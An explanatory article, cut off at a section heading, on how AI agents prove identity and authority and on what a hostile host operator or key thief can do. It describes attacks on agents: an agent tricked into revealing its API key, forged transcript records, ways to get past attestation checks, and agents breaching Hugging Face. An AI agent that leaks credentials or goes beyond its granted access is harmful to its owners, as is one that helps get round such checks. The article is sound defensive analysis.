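# Why AI agents need identity and authorisation that survive a compromised host machine

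## How does an AI agent show who it is and what it may do?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a task, calls outside tools to carry it out, and acts for a person or organisation with little supervision between steps. Companies use agents to write and deploy software, decide insurance claims and order supplies. For most of this work the agent has to log in to a service, which must check who is asking (*authentication*) and whether that party may have what it asks for (*authorisation*). Most of the tools for both checks are older than AI agents.

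Imagine a company with a purchasing agent that can charge the company's card. The agent can also read a folder of finance documents, because it needs budgets and supplier contracts to decide what to buy. The company is the agent's *owner*, the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that delegates authority to it. The agent runs on a *host*, which is a machine together with its operating system, firmware and hypervisor (the software that splits one physical machine into several virtual ones). The *operator* is whoever controls the host. This could be the company's own administrator, a cloud provider or an intruder. The card processor and the file store are *relying parties*, services that check an agent's credentials before acting on a request. A *credential* is any secret or signed statement that the agent presents to them.

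An agent's owner and the operator of its host machine are often different people, even inside one firm. Bursell (2026) points out in *Protecting Agentic AI Workloads with Confidential Computing* that a system administrator does not normally have the chief financial officer's authority. The administrator should therefore not have the authority of the chief financial officer's agent either, but does run the machine that the agent runs on.

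*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, describes how an agent works. The agent program sends the language model the task and whatever it has learned so far, and the model sends back output that selects a tool. The program calls the tool, adds the result to what it sends the model, and repeats the process until the task is done. The program therefore holds the credentials and does the logging in, while the model, which often runs on another company's servers, only proposes tool calls. The draft forbids giving the model any access to credentials, because text it reads during the task, in an email or on a web page, could manipulate it into disclosing them, an attack known as prompt injection.

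### A name and a proof

According to Bursell, most agents need an identity and a way to authorise actions. The identity is usually a unique identifier such as a UUID, a 128-bit number long enough that two programs will practically never get the same one by chance. Agents usually authorise actions with a key pair, made up of a private key they keep secret and a public key they publish.

A UUID names an agent but doesn't prove that a request came from it, because the UUID appears in requests and log files, and anyone who has seen it can copy it into their own request. Kasselman and colleagues therefore treat an identifier as insufficient unless the agent can show cryptographically that it controls the identifier. The agent does this by using its private key to create digital signatures.

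A toy version of ECDSA, a signature method widely used on the web, shows how. It uses the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, keeping only remainders after division by 17, and the point G = (5, 1) on that curve. A rule for the curve adds two points to get another, and 3·G means G + G + G. The multiples of G repeat every 19 steps, passing through 18 different points and then a "zero" point. The purchasing agent picks the private key d = 3 and publishes Q = 3·G = (10, 6) as its public key.

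To sign an order, the agent first hashes it. A hash function turns a message of any length into a fixed-length number, and even a small change to the message gives a different number. Say the hash is h = 8. The agent picks a fresh secret number, k = 5, and computes 5·G = (9, 16). It keeps the first coordinate, r = 9, and then computes

s = (h + r·d) / k = (8 + 9·3) / 5 = 7, with remainders after division by 19.

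The signature is the pair (9, 7). The card processor has the order, the public key and the signature, and it computes (h/s)·G + (r/s)·Q. Division here also works on remainders: h/s is 8/7, which is 12, because 7 × 12 = 84 leaves 8 after division by 19. By the same rule, r/s is 9/7, which is 4. The processor therefore adds 12·G and 4·Q and gets (9, 16). The first coordinate equals r, so the processor accepts the signature. If someone had altered the order so that its hash was 9, the sum would have been (10, 11), and the processor would have rejected the signature because the first coordinate would not equal r.

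The sum works because Q is d·G, so the processor's expression simplifies to ((h + r·d)/s)·G, which is k·G, the point the agent started from. The processor never learns d or k. On a curve with 19 multiples of G, anyone can find d by trying each one. P-256, a standard curve in real deployments, has roughly 10⁷⁷ multiples, and no publicly known method recovers d from Q on existing computers in any useful time.

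The card processor can verify only that whoever signed the order held the private key, the number 3. It has to infer that the signer was the purchasing agent, and the inference holds only while nobody else has the key. A thief who takes an agent's private key gets every capability that the owner delegated through it. Bursell's examples are access to private files and unlimited charges to a company credit card.

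### Tokens that anyone can use, and tokens tied to a key

Services usually issue tokens, strings that stand for a permission someone has already granted, and rarely ask for a raw signature on each order. The simplest kind is a *bearer token*, which works for whoever holds it. An API key, the long string that a service gives a developer to paste into a program, is a bearer credential that usually never expires. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agents because the keys have no cryptographic tie to anybody, convey no identity and are awkward to replace. *Back to the Future*, an article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same criticisms and adds that API keys usually give access to a whole service when the agent needs only part of it.

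A *key-bound token* works only with a fresh signature from a particular private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), also known as RFC 9449, sets out the common way of doing this. When the agent asks for a token, it signs the request and attaches its public key, and the issuer ties the token to that key, for example by writing a hash of the key into the token. Each time the agent uses the token, it also sends a small signed proof containing the type of request (GET to read, POST to submit), the destination address, the time, a random identifier and a hash of the token. The relying party must refuse the request unless the signature is valid, the type and address match the request it received, the time is recent, the hash matches the token, and the public key is the one the token is bound to.

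An attacker who finds such a token in a log file cannot use it, and a dishonest service that received the token legitimately cannot use it elsewhere. The token is a large improvement on a bearer token, but it has two limits that matter for the purchasing agent.

DPoP signs only the type and address of a request, not its body. If the agent submits a charge of €400, the amount is in the body, so its integrity depends on the encrypted connection. Another IETF method, HTTP Message Signatures, has a profile for workloads that requires a signature over a digest of the body.

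The other limit concerns code that runs where the key is. Fett and colleagues discuss malicious script inside a browser application, which may be unable to copy the key but can still sign with it. The script could also sign proofs dated in the future and send them elsewhere with the token, unless the server requires each proof to contain an unpredictable number that it has just issued. Fett and colleagues think there is most likely no feasible defence at this layer against misuse of the key where it is stored, and they declare such misuse out of scope.

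### One delegation, from consent to purchase

The purchasing agent still needs somebody to give it authority. The usual way to do this is with OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an application may use your account. The company's *identity provider*, the service that logs its employees in, can issue the tokens. A delegation in which the finance director consents for the company works as follows.

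1. The agent sends the director's browser to the identity provider with a request for permission to charge the card and read the finance folder. The director logs in, preferably with a passkey, and approves. The agent never sees the director's password.
2. The identity provider sends a short code back through the browser. The agent exchanges the code for an access token, and in doing so proves its own identity with its own credential.
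3. The agent wants to make a purchase, and for that it needs only the card. It goes back to the identity provider and asks for a narrower token. It submits the token from the previous step as evidence of whose authority it is using (the *subject token*) and its own credential as evidence of who is acting (the *actor token*).
4. The identity provider validates both, applies the company's policy and signs a new token.
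5. The agent presents the new token, with a DPoP proof, to the tool server that handles payments.

The exchange in steps 3 and 4 follows Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, known as RFC 8693. The token that comes out is a signed list of named fields. For the purchasing agent it might look like this:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| iss | the company's identity provider | identifies the issuer |
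| sub | the finance director | the person whose authority the agent uses |
| act | the purchasing agent | the party now acting |
| aud | the payment tool server | the only server that should accept the token |
| scope | charge the card | the permitted action |
| exp | five minutes from now | the end of the token's life |
| cnf | a hash of the agent's public key | ties the token to the agent's key |

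The *act* field distinguishes delegation from impersonation. If the agent had submitted only the director's token, the issuer could only have returned an impersonation token. Jones and colleagues define impersonation as making the acting party indistinguishable from the person it acts for, so the payment records would show that the finance director bought the toner. Even when the agent submits both tokens, the issuer may decide not to name both parties in the new one.

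The tool server in step 5 uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 and which is now the common way to connect agents to outside services. An MCP server is a program, often a small one on the same machine as the agent, that offers tools such as "charge card" or "read file". It calls the real service when the agent uses a tool, so it needs a credential for that service. Kasselman and colleagues warn against forwarding the agent's token to the card processor, since a token can be stolen from any party that handles it. The tool server should instead exchange the agent's token for its own, in which *act* names the tool server and a nested *act* records the agent as a previous actor. When the card processor applies its access rules, it must ignore that history and consider only the current actor and the token's main fields.

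MCP had none of this at first. It added OAuth support in its March 2025 revision, according to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025). *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), which proposes giving agents something like passkeys, notes that MCP authorisation still issues bearer tokens by default and has no rule about where the client keeps its keys. The scope in the table is also crude, because it lets the agent charge the card any amount. Several designs therefore add a *mandate*, a statement signed by a person that limits what an agent may do, where and until when.

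### Where the agent's own credential comes from

In step 2 the agent proved its identity with a credential it already had, and something must have issued that credential too. Cloud engineers met this problem years ago with ordinary server programs, which start and stop by the thousand and have no employee to type in a password. Their solution is called workload identity, where a workload is any running piece of software.

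The most established scheme is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. Each workload gets an identifier made of a trust domain, such as the company's, and a path, such as finance/purchasing-agent. When the workload starts, a provisioning component collects evidence about it, such as which machine it is on and what the orchestration system has recorded about it. If the evidence satisfies the company's policy, the component issues a short-lived credential and renews it automatically before it expires. An IETF working group, WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), is generalising the same model. Most of the credential formats contain a public key, so the workload has to sign with the matching private key to use them. One SPIFFE format, the JWT-SVID, is a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use.

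According to *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026), SPIFFE establishes which node or container is running, but not which model is running inside it. Two agents with the same program and different instructions could pass the same check. Ramil and colleagues propose adding fingerprints of the model and of its behaviour to the identity, along with an identifier that the agent derives from its own public key, so that no central registrar has to issue it. Deriving the identifier this way does not restrict who can read the agent's private key.

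The evidence that a provisioning component collects could include a report from a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor designed to isolate code and data from the rest of the machine. Kasselman and colleagues list such reports among many possible signals but require none of them. They also say that storing private keys in protective hardware reduces the risk of theft, but they don't require it.

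A group within the OpenID Foundation, which maintains much of the web's login technology, wrote *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026). It calls for agents to keep their secrets in protected hardware where it is available, and for agent frameworks to use that hardware by default. It also calls for every agent to have an identity distinct from its user's, for tokens that expire within minutes for most operations, and for an end to API keys.

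None of this is a finished standard for agents. The WIMSE group had not called for adoption of the agent draft by Kasselman and colleagues when its chairs reported to the IETF in July 2026. By 9 September it had adopted the draft and replaced it with a working-group draft under a new name. There are also many competing proposals, "too much for one person to read" according to the minutes of a June meeting of the OAuth working group of the IETF (2026). One participant had asked Claude to gather every submission on agents and delegation, and reported 32 in six months, seven of them on the mechanics of delegation.

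Lombardo co-wrote the adopted draft and explains the thinking behind it in *Assembly Required*. He says the identity community spent most of two decades building these tools, and agents can use them in combination. I think that is sensible for most of the problem, but the existing tools do not always fit.

Existing specifications define the *act* field but give no consistent way to represent an agent across different kinds of token. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) therefore proposes a common way to fill in the field.

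NIST is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and NIST now plans a demonstration. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for super intelligence, replaces the paper's "AI"), still lists the project as soliciting comments.

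### What agents use in practice

Most agents in the field work very differently from the five steps above. The most often quoted figures come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study of some 5,200 open-source MCP servers by the security company Astrix. It found that 88% of the servers need credentials, 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. A personal access token is a long-lived string that carries a user's permissions.

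These figures are less precise than they look. Skverer's team found 5,205 repositories on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and had a language model read each one's README, the page that explains how to install the program. About 30% were not real MCP servers, which leaves roughly 3,700. The model could not classify the credentials of another 26.4% of servers, and Skverer concedes that it probably misjudged some of the yes-or-no answers behind the 88%. A README shows what a developer recommends, which may differ from what a careful company deploys. Astrix also sells products that manage such credentials.

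Still, the main finding seems sound. Among the servers whose credentials the model could classify, static secrets outnumbered OAuth by about six to one. Even if every server in the "unknown" group used OAuth, the OAuth share would be about 35%, still well below 53%. The study is over a year old, so OAuth's share may well have grown. Newer evidence on leaks is consistent with the finding, though. Ganesan cites a 2026 survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid.

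Some of this is beyond the agent developer's control. Trail of Bits notes that many services do not support OAuth, so a tool that connects to them has to ask for an API key. In March 2026 the OpenID Foundation group reported that direct access to most language-model services, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, still required an API key. Its members had also seen private equity firms whose assistants logged in to email with a partner's credentials, and tokens valid for four months stored in vaults for agents to use.

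### Where the secret sits

While the purchasing agent runs, each of its possible credentials has a physical location, and for most of them that location is the host.

| Credential | What the agent must present | Where the secret sits |
|---|---|---|
| API key or personal access token | the string | a configuration file on disk, then the environment variables and memory of the tool server |
| OAuth bearer token | the string, before it expires | the memory of the agent or tool server, sometimes with a copy on disk |
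| Key-bound token | the token and a fresh signature | the token in memory; the private key in memory, in the operating system's key store or in a security chip |
| SPIFFE or WIMSE credential with a key | the credential and a signature | the private key usually in the agent's memory, with a new key at renewal |
| SPIFFE JWT-SVID | the string, before it expires | the agent's memory |

Environment variables are settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. In Skverer's survey, 79% of API keys were passed this way. Astrix's own remedy keeps the key out of the configuration file by fetching it from a remote vault at start-up, but then places it in the tool server's environment variables.

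Ganesan proposes that relying parties grade agents by where their keys are stored. Level 0 is a key in ordinary software. Level 1 is a key in the operating system's key store without separate hardware, or a cloud workload identity alone. Level 2 is a key in dedicated hardware such as a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that signs on request and does not release the key. Level 3 puts both the key and the agent's code inside a trusted execution environment. A typical purchasing agent, which keeps the card processor's API key in a configuration file, does not reach level 0 because it has no private key. Level 2 protects the private key, but the program that tells the chip what to sign still runs in the host's ordinary memory.

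## What can whoever controls the machine do to a running agent?

The host holds the purchasing agent's instructions, the results of its work and most of its secrets. Bursell, who directs the Confidential Computing Consortium (an industry body that promotes protected hardware), argues that this leaves an agent's identity and authority "fundamentally insecure" on ordinary computers. The argument has three steps.

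1. On an ordinary computer, whoever controls the infrastructure controls everything that runs on it. Containers and virtual machines do not change this.
2. The people who run the infrastructure often lack the authority that the owner gave the agent, as with the system administrator and the finance chief.
3. The owner therefore has to protect the agent from the infrastructure. Nobody else should be able to change its identifier (integrity) or read the keys with which it authorises actions (confidentiality).

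Bursell writes that without such protection, every agent with significant capabilities would need separate servers that its owner owns, controls and operates. Taken literally, this requirement would mean that the finance chief had to administer a server.

### Does control of the machine give control of the agent?

Whoever controls the kernel, the core of the operating system, can access a running agent's memory. The kernel controls which parts of memory each program may use and keeps ordinary programs out of each other's parts, so it needs access to all of them. A hypervisor has the same power over the kernels of the virtual machines it runs. Encrypting the disk and the network connection does not prevent this, because the agent has to decrypt a key or a message before using it, and the decrypted copy is in memory.

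The best counterexample is the Nitro System, the platform on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs its customers' virtual machines. AWS states that nobody can log in to a Nitro host or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Even the most privileged staff do maintenance through a limited set of logged commands that give no access to customer data. If so, individual employees don't have the power described in Bursell's first step. The company still has it in some form, since AWS writes the software that enforces the restriction and could presumably write a version without it.

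Contracts and audits give customers some assurance, but they do not rule out interference by whoever controls the machine. In conference slides, AWS (2026) points to service terms that make the restrictions legally binding, and to a review in which the security company NCC Group affirmed all of Nitro's security claims. Many companies trust a cloud provider with their payroll on much the same basis. But according to Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, AWS commissioned the review, which covered Nitro's architecture in late 2022. A design review cannot establish what software is on a particular host today. A contract gives the customer a claim against AWS after a breach, but it does not bind an intruder or the customer's own administrators.

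AWS agrees with Bursell about those administrators. Its *Isolate data from your own operators* says that customers with highly sensitive data might consider keeping even their own operators out of the virtual machine. The second step does not hold for everyone, though. A freelance developer who runs an agent on a laptop is both its owner and its rightful operator, and so needs to worry only about intruders.

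Bursell says that healthcare and finance applications have very similar requirements, so none of this is unique to AI. How much is at stake with an agent depends on the authority it holds. Similarly, the Confidential Computing Consortium's *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035* says that the risk from a compromised key grows with the privileges attached to it.

### Degrees of control

"Controlling the machine" covers very different amounts of power, and a remedy that works against one operator can fail against another.

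| Control | What it gives | Who may have it |
|---|---|---|
| Another program of the same user | the user's files, other programs' environment variables and, on some systems, their memory | malware, a malicious software package |
| Administrator or kernel | the files and memory of every program, and the power to replace any of them | a system administrator, an intruder with an administrator's login |
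| Hypervisor | the memory and disks of whole virtual machines, from outside | a cloud provider, an in-house virtualisation team, anyone who steals their login |
| Firmware | code that starts before the hypervisor and can survive a reinstallation | a hardware supplier, an intruder who has altered an update |
| Physical access | the memory chips and the wiring | data-centre staff, a thief |

The weakest of these was enough for a real theft. The security company Hudson Rock found that malware on a user's computer had copied the files of OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. They included an access token, the private key with which the user's device signed messages, the agent's memory files and a file of instructions for its behaviour. The malware copied files that looked sensitive and had no special feature for AI agents. Hudson Rock's chief technology officer told The Hacker News (2026) that it was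 probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf program active since 2018. Hudson Rock describes what a thief could do with the key but does not report that anyone used it.

Keeping keys out of files would not have been enough either. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that under all three, a program could read the environment variables, including API keys, of another program run by the same user. Such a program can often write as well as read. Each agent saves a transcript so that it can resume a session later. When Li and colleagues inserted a forged record in the right format, each agent loaded it as a message from the user in all eight of its runs.

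Intruders do not have to break the hypervisor if they can log in to the virtualisation console that manages it. *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), a malware analysis by the US agencies CISA and NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, describes one such case. Intruders whom the agencies link to the Chinese state copied an organisation's directory of accounts, which gave them the credentials of a managed service provider, an outside firm that runs a customer's computers. They used those credentials to reach the virtualisation console and kept their access from April 2024 until at least September 2025. They also exported cryptographic keys from the server that handled the organisation's logins.

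An intruder with access to such a console can copy a snapshot of a virtual machine and extract credentials from the copy. Google Cloud reports at least two cases in which intruders cloned important servers, including identity providers and the kind of secret vaults where a careful company would keep its agents' secrets. The method doesn't depend on what the virtual machine runs, so it would also work on one running a purchasing agent.

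An attacker with physical access to the machine can, for example, carry out a cold boot attack by restarting the machine or removing its memory chips, then reading the memory before its contents fade. The Confidential Computing Consortium lists this as one way to extract an agent's data.

These degrees do not follow a strict order. Ganesan, whose scheme grades agents by where they keep their keys, treats control of the software image that a cloud machine starts from as a separate case. An attacker with that control can change the agent before it starts, without controlling the hardware underneath. A finance chief may also overestimate the protection offered by a confidential virtual machine, which is a whole virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment. It is designed to shut out the hypervisor, but an administrator who can log in as root, the all-powerful account inside that virtual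 machine, can still read the agent's memory.

The operator may also act unwillingly, since a court can order a cloud provider to copy a customer's machine, and service terms normally give way to such an order. AI agents can also be the intruders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and obtained root access to one server, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*.

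### Where the operator fits among other adversaries

In a survey of protected hardware for agents, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, sort adversaries into four classes.

| Class | What the adversary can do |
|---|---|
| A1, external attacker | feed the agent malicious text and watch its visible behaviour |
| A2, compromised co-tenant | run a program on the same cloud hardware and spy through side channels such as memory timing |
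| A3, malicious infrastructure operator | control the hypervisor, the cloud's management system and the hardware configuration |
| A4, compromised agent | send false messages to agents that work with it, or corrupt memory they share |

Forough and colleagues label the hostile operator A3 and call it the main adversary that protected hardware is meant to defeat. In their model, the operator can read and modify unprotected memory, intercept unencrypted input and output, and decide when the agent runs. They treat invasive physical attacks as a remaining risk outside the model.

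The four classes match the lower degrees of control only loosely. The malware that took the OpenClaw key belongs to none of them, because it needed neither a hypervisor nor a side channel and did more than feed the agent text. An administrator who logs in inside the virtual machine doesn't belong to any of them either. A product that defends against A3 could therefore leave the purchasing agent open to the kind of theft that Hudson Rock found.

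### What the operator can do with that control

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) assumes an adversary who can read and change unprotected memory, tamper with input and output, delay the agent's work, and replay or forge messages. An adversary with these powers threatens more than the purchasing agent's key.

Reading the key is the simplest attack. To compute the toy signature from the previous section, s = (h + r·d)/k, the agent needs its private key d = 3 in memory, along with the one-time secret k = 5. An operator who finds d has the key. Seeing k once is just as good, because anyone who handles the signed order knows h, r and s, and can rearrange the formula:

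d = (s·k − h)/r = (7·5 − 8)/9 = 3.

An operator who copies a credential can use it from any machine until the relying parties stop accepting it. A snapshot preserves the disk, and sometimes the memory, as it was at one moment, so the operator has time to search it for credentials. A five-minute token will probably have expired by the time the operator finds it, but a long-lived private key or an API key will still work.

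An operator can change the agent's identifier, but the effect depends on what the relying party checks. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, lists self-declared identity strings among the tools an impersonator can use. If the file store accepts such a string on its own, the operator only has to edit a configuration file. If the store also requires a signature, the operator needs a credential that matches the new identifier.

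If the company uses SPIFFE, the host may supply that credential. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker with root access can disguise a program as another one, so that SPIFFE's component on the machine issues it the other program's credential. If a payroll agent runs on the same machine as the purchasing agent, the operator can act as either. Unit 42 has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack, but it advises treating the compromise of a machine as the compromise of every identity assigned to it.

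The operator can also change the agent without touching its name or key. The agent's prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each task, is text in a file and then in memory. A setting determines which language model the agent calls, and its tools are ordinary programs. The operator could add a line to the prompt that favours one supplier, substitute a different model, or install a "charge card" tool that pays a second account. The agent would still sign the resulting orders with its genuine key.

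The operator can mislead an agent without altering it, because the agent acts on what its tools return. A budget may travel from the file store over an encrypted connection, but the tool server decrypts it on the host, where the operator can change the figures before the agent reads them. Li and colleagues tested a small version of this by giving agents a false date or time. A false date in a file changed nothing in 30 runs, because the agents ran the system's date command, but a false time returned by a tool fooled them in all 15 runs. The date command does not protect against a hostile operator, who also controls the system clock.

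Finally, the operator can use a key without copying it. Suppose the company moves the private key d into a security chip that never releases it. The chip computes (h + r·d)/k for whatever hash h the host sends. The operator can replace h = 8 with the hash of a different order, and the chip will return a valid signature on that order. Fett and colleagues declared this misuse out of scope for key-bound tokens. The chip does prevent the operator from signing after losing control of the host.

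The chip also shows that Bursell's third step, which asks for integrity for identities and confidentiality for keys, gives too little weight to protecting the agent itself. Bursell lists that protection, which ensures that nobody can change the agent's "mission", as a further assurance that agents typically need. It belongs beside the other two because a secret key does the owner little good if the operator decides what it signs.

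### An altered agent with an unaltered key

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, measured how often changes to an agent get past identity checks. They simulated eight organisations that resemble universities, each with five agents for work such as admissions and financial aid. The attack tests used two of the organisations. ATI adds four kinds of check that can block a request or action:

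- *Identity*: the agent signs each request with its private key.
- *Trust*: a recognised organisation has certified the key, and the certificate is valid.
- *Attestation*: the agent's model, tools and prompt match the approved versions.
- *Policy*: rules restrict individual tool calls, for example by refusing changes that another organisation requests.

Nguyen and Husain tried 14 attacks on agents running five language models. They wrote five wordings of each attack and ran each wording three times on each model, so most attacks had 75 trials for each set of checks tested. A panel of five models judged whether each attack had failed. With no checks, 43% of attacks failed, mostly because the model itself refused. This rose to 49%, 61%, 76% and finally 84% as Nguyen and Husain added the checks in turn. Normal tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92%) as without them (91%).

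Three of the attacks change the agent but not its key or certificate. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the attack failed.

| Attack | No checks | Identity and trust | With attestation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped model | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Tampered tool | 79 | 81 | 100 |
| Edited prompt | 27 | 27 (filled in, not measured) | 100 |

A signature check can't detect these attacks, since the right key signs every request. In the clearest case, Nguyen and Husain replaced the approved model with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did the job, so there was no malicious instruction for any model to refuse. The tampered-tool attack usually failed even without checks, because the false content and instructions the tool returned were often obvious enough for the model to reject.

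The headline figure deserves less weight than these rows. It is an average over 14 attacks, so it depends on which attacks are included, and some of its entries are deduced from how the checks work. For the 11 attacks that Nguyen and Husain measured at every stage, containment rose from 40% to 80%. Results that no check should have affected still moved by 10 to 25 points, so the gain for the tampered tool, taken alone, could be noise. Four of the five judges were also among the models tested. The tested models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are old and weak by current standards. Newer ones may refuse more of the attacks, but better refusals would not help with the swapped model.

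The attestation check stopped all three attacks in every trial, but the attackers in those trials did not control the host. In the simulation, the check runs in the same process as the agent. Just before the agent calls its model, the check compares the model, the tool's name and a hash of the prompt with values recorded at set-up. An operator who can write to that process has several ways around it:

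- change the recorded values to match the altered agent;
- remove the comparison;
- let the check see the approved prompt, then replace the prompt before it reaches the model.

Whoever controls the host can still deceive another organisation that checks the agent's configuration, if the check relies on a report from that host. In ATI's design for real deployments, the agent's identity token lists its approved configuration, and each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running now. The receiving organisation compares the two, but the agent's own host produces the report. A hostile operator can run an altered agent, write a report that describes the approved one, and sign it with the key on the host. The receiving organisation would then find a valid signature and matching configurations.

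Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that ATI can detect unauthorised changes on a trustworthy host but not false reports from a compromised one. They suggest moving the measurement into hardware that the host's software cannot alter, but their prototype does not do this.

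## What can a thief do with an agent's key?

A thief who has copied the purchasing agent's credentials no longer needs the host. The real agent keeps running while the thief sends requests from another machine, and the card processor and file store accept them. Bursell's worst case was a thief who could make unlimited charges to the company's card, but in practice the charges are limited, mostly by which credential the thief copied and how long the company takes to notice.

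### Tokens expire, but a private key can get new ones

| What the thief has | What the thief can do | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A bearer token | everything the token permits, from any machine | the token expires or the issuer revokes it |
| A key-bound token without its key | almost nothing, since each request needs a fresh signature | (nothing to end) |
| The agent's private key | sign as the agent and obtain new tokens | the identity provider rejects the key and the last tokens expire |
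| The identity provider's signing key | write tokens for any user or agent | every relying party rejects the key |

The purchasing agent's card token expires after five minutes and is useless without the agent's private key. A thief who has the key can log in to the identity provider as the agent and ask for a new token every five minutes. To issue one, the provider also requires the token from the finance director's consent, but the agent usually keeps that, and whatever renews it, in the same memory as the key. To stop the thief, the company has to make the identity provider reject the key. Even then, the last token issued works until it expires, unless the card processor checks for revocations.

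Changing the key frequently helps more. A SPIFFE workload usually gets a new key at each renewal, so a stolen key soon becomes useless to a thief who has lost access to the host. Anyone who still has access can copy the new key.

Attackers have already used one stolen credential to obtain new ones. In May 2026 an attacker got code running on the machine that builds releases of TanStack, a software project distributed through npm, the registry from which JavaScript developers download each other's packages. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321*, the code read an identity token from another program's memory. The internet company Akamai says the code then exchanged that token for publishing credentials through npm's own exchange service. The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*.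 TanStack correctly says that nobody stole its npm tokens, because npm issued the attacker new ones. Tokens as short-lived as the purchasing agent's would have made little difference to an attack that took six minutes.

### How much money can the thief spend?

For payments, the loss has a simple upper bound:

loss ≤ a × r × T

Here a is the largest payment the card processor will accept, r is the rate at which it accepts payments, and T is the time from the thief's first payment until the credential stops working. Suppose the processor accepts payments of up to $200, one every 10 seconds, and the thief has a bearer token valid for an hour. The thief can make 360 payments, for a total of $72,000. If somebody notices after ten minutes and the processor stops accepting the token at once, the thief can make only 60 payments, for a total of $12,000.

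A thief who has the agent's private key can use it with no fixed time limit. If they start on Friday evening and nobody checks the account for 60 hours, they could make 21,600 payments worth $4.32 million, though the card's limit would normally stop them long before then.

The bound holds only if the processor enforces a and r. A thief doesn't have to keep to the agent's usual $200 payments, and the card token described earlier permits charges of any amount. If the processor doesn't limit a, one payment could do as much damage as an hour of payments.

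A theft from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, shows how large T can get (METR, 2026). One of its researchers was running agents on a personal rented server, and a bug had silently disabled the login page. In March 2026 an attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, which the agent revealed. Kasselman and colleagues' rule that a model should never have access to credentials is meant to prevent this. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 of credits, or nearly $29,000 a day.

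METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed. Its staff were used to very heavy usage and spurious error messages, not everyone could see on the internal dashboard which requests the AI company had refused for exceeding its rate limits, and the credits were free, so no bill arrived. At the time, METR also could not set a spending limit on this kind of key. The damage was purely financial because the key gave access only to publicly available models. METR kept the keys to unreleased models behind stricter barriers.

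An attacker can spend even faster. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a team of three developers in Mexico whose AI bill was normally about $180 a month. They say someone obtained their Google Cloud key in February 2026 and ran up about $82,000 in two days. That is roughly $41,000 a day, well above the METR attacker's average, but METR lost about seven times as much in total because the spending went on for three weeks.

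Criminals also resell this kind of access. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that the security company Bitsight found stolen AI keys powering an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums, leaving the keys' owners to pay for its scans.

An agent that pays from an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet is worse off than one with a company card. Anyone with the wallet's private key can transfer its funds, and no issuer can revoke the key. A thief can send the whole balance in one transaction, so the owner could lose everything in the wallet even if somebody notices the theft quickly.

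### Why are stolen files different?

The thief can also read the finance folder, where the time limit gives much less protection. Over an ordinary 100-megabit connection, a thief can copy about 3.75 gigabytes in five minutes, which is more than most folders of budgets and contracts contain. Revoking the credential stops further reading but does not remove the copies. Unlike a payment, which a bank can sometimes reverse, the disclosure of suppliers' prices to a competitor cannot be undone.

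Files often contain other credentials, so one theft can lead to many more. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises*, for example, traces the August 2025 "s1ngularity" attack on Nx, a popular tool for building software, to one stolen credential. A flaw in an automated workflow let the attackers steal the project's npm publishing token, which they used to publish malicious versions of Nx. Installing one of these versions also ran a script that searched the developer's machine for keys, tokens and cryptocurrency wallets.

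GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025) counts 2,349 distinct credentials stolen from 1,079 developer systems. The number of systems is approximate because, as the detailed figures show, GitGuardian counted the public GitHub repositories to which the malware uploaded what it collected, where anyone could have taken the credentials. GitHub soon deleted most of the repositories, but about half of the credentials still worked when GitGuardian tested them, probably because many owners did not know about the theft.

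On 28 August the attackers used some of the stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public. GitGuardian found 82,901 more secrets in them, of which 11,168 were valid. By then, revoking the GitHub tokens could not make the contents private again.

The malware also tried to use AI agents to find sensitive files. It targeted AI command-line programs such as Claude and Gemini on 366 systems and asked them to write a list of these files, but the list appeared on only 95. GitGuardian thinks many of the programs refused, and some replied that they would not run what looked like credential harvesting. The refusals probably did little to protect the victims, because the script searched the usual places for credentials itself.

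### A worm that logs in as its victims

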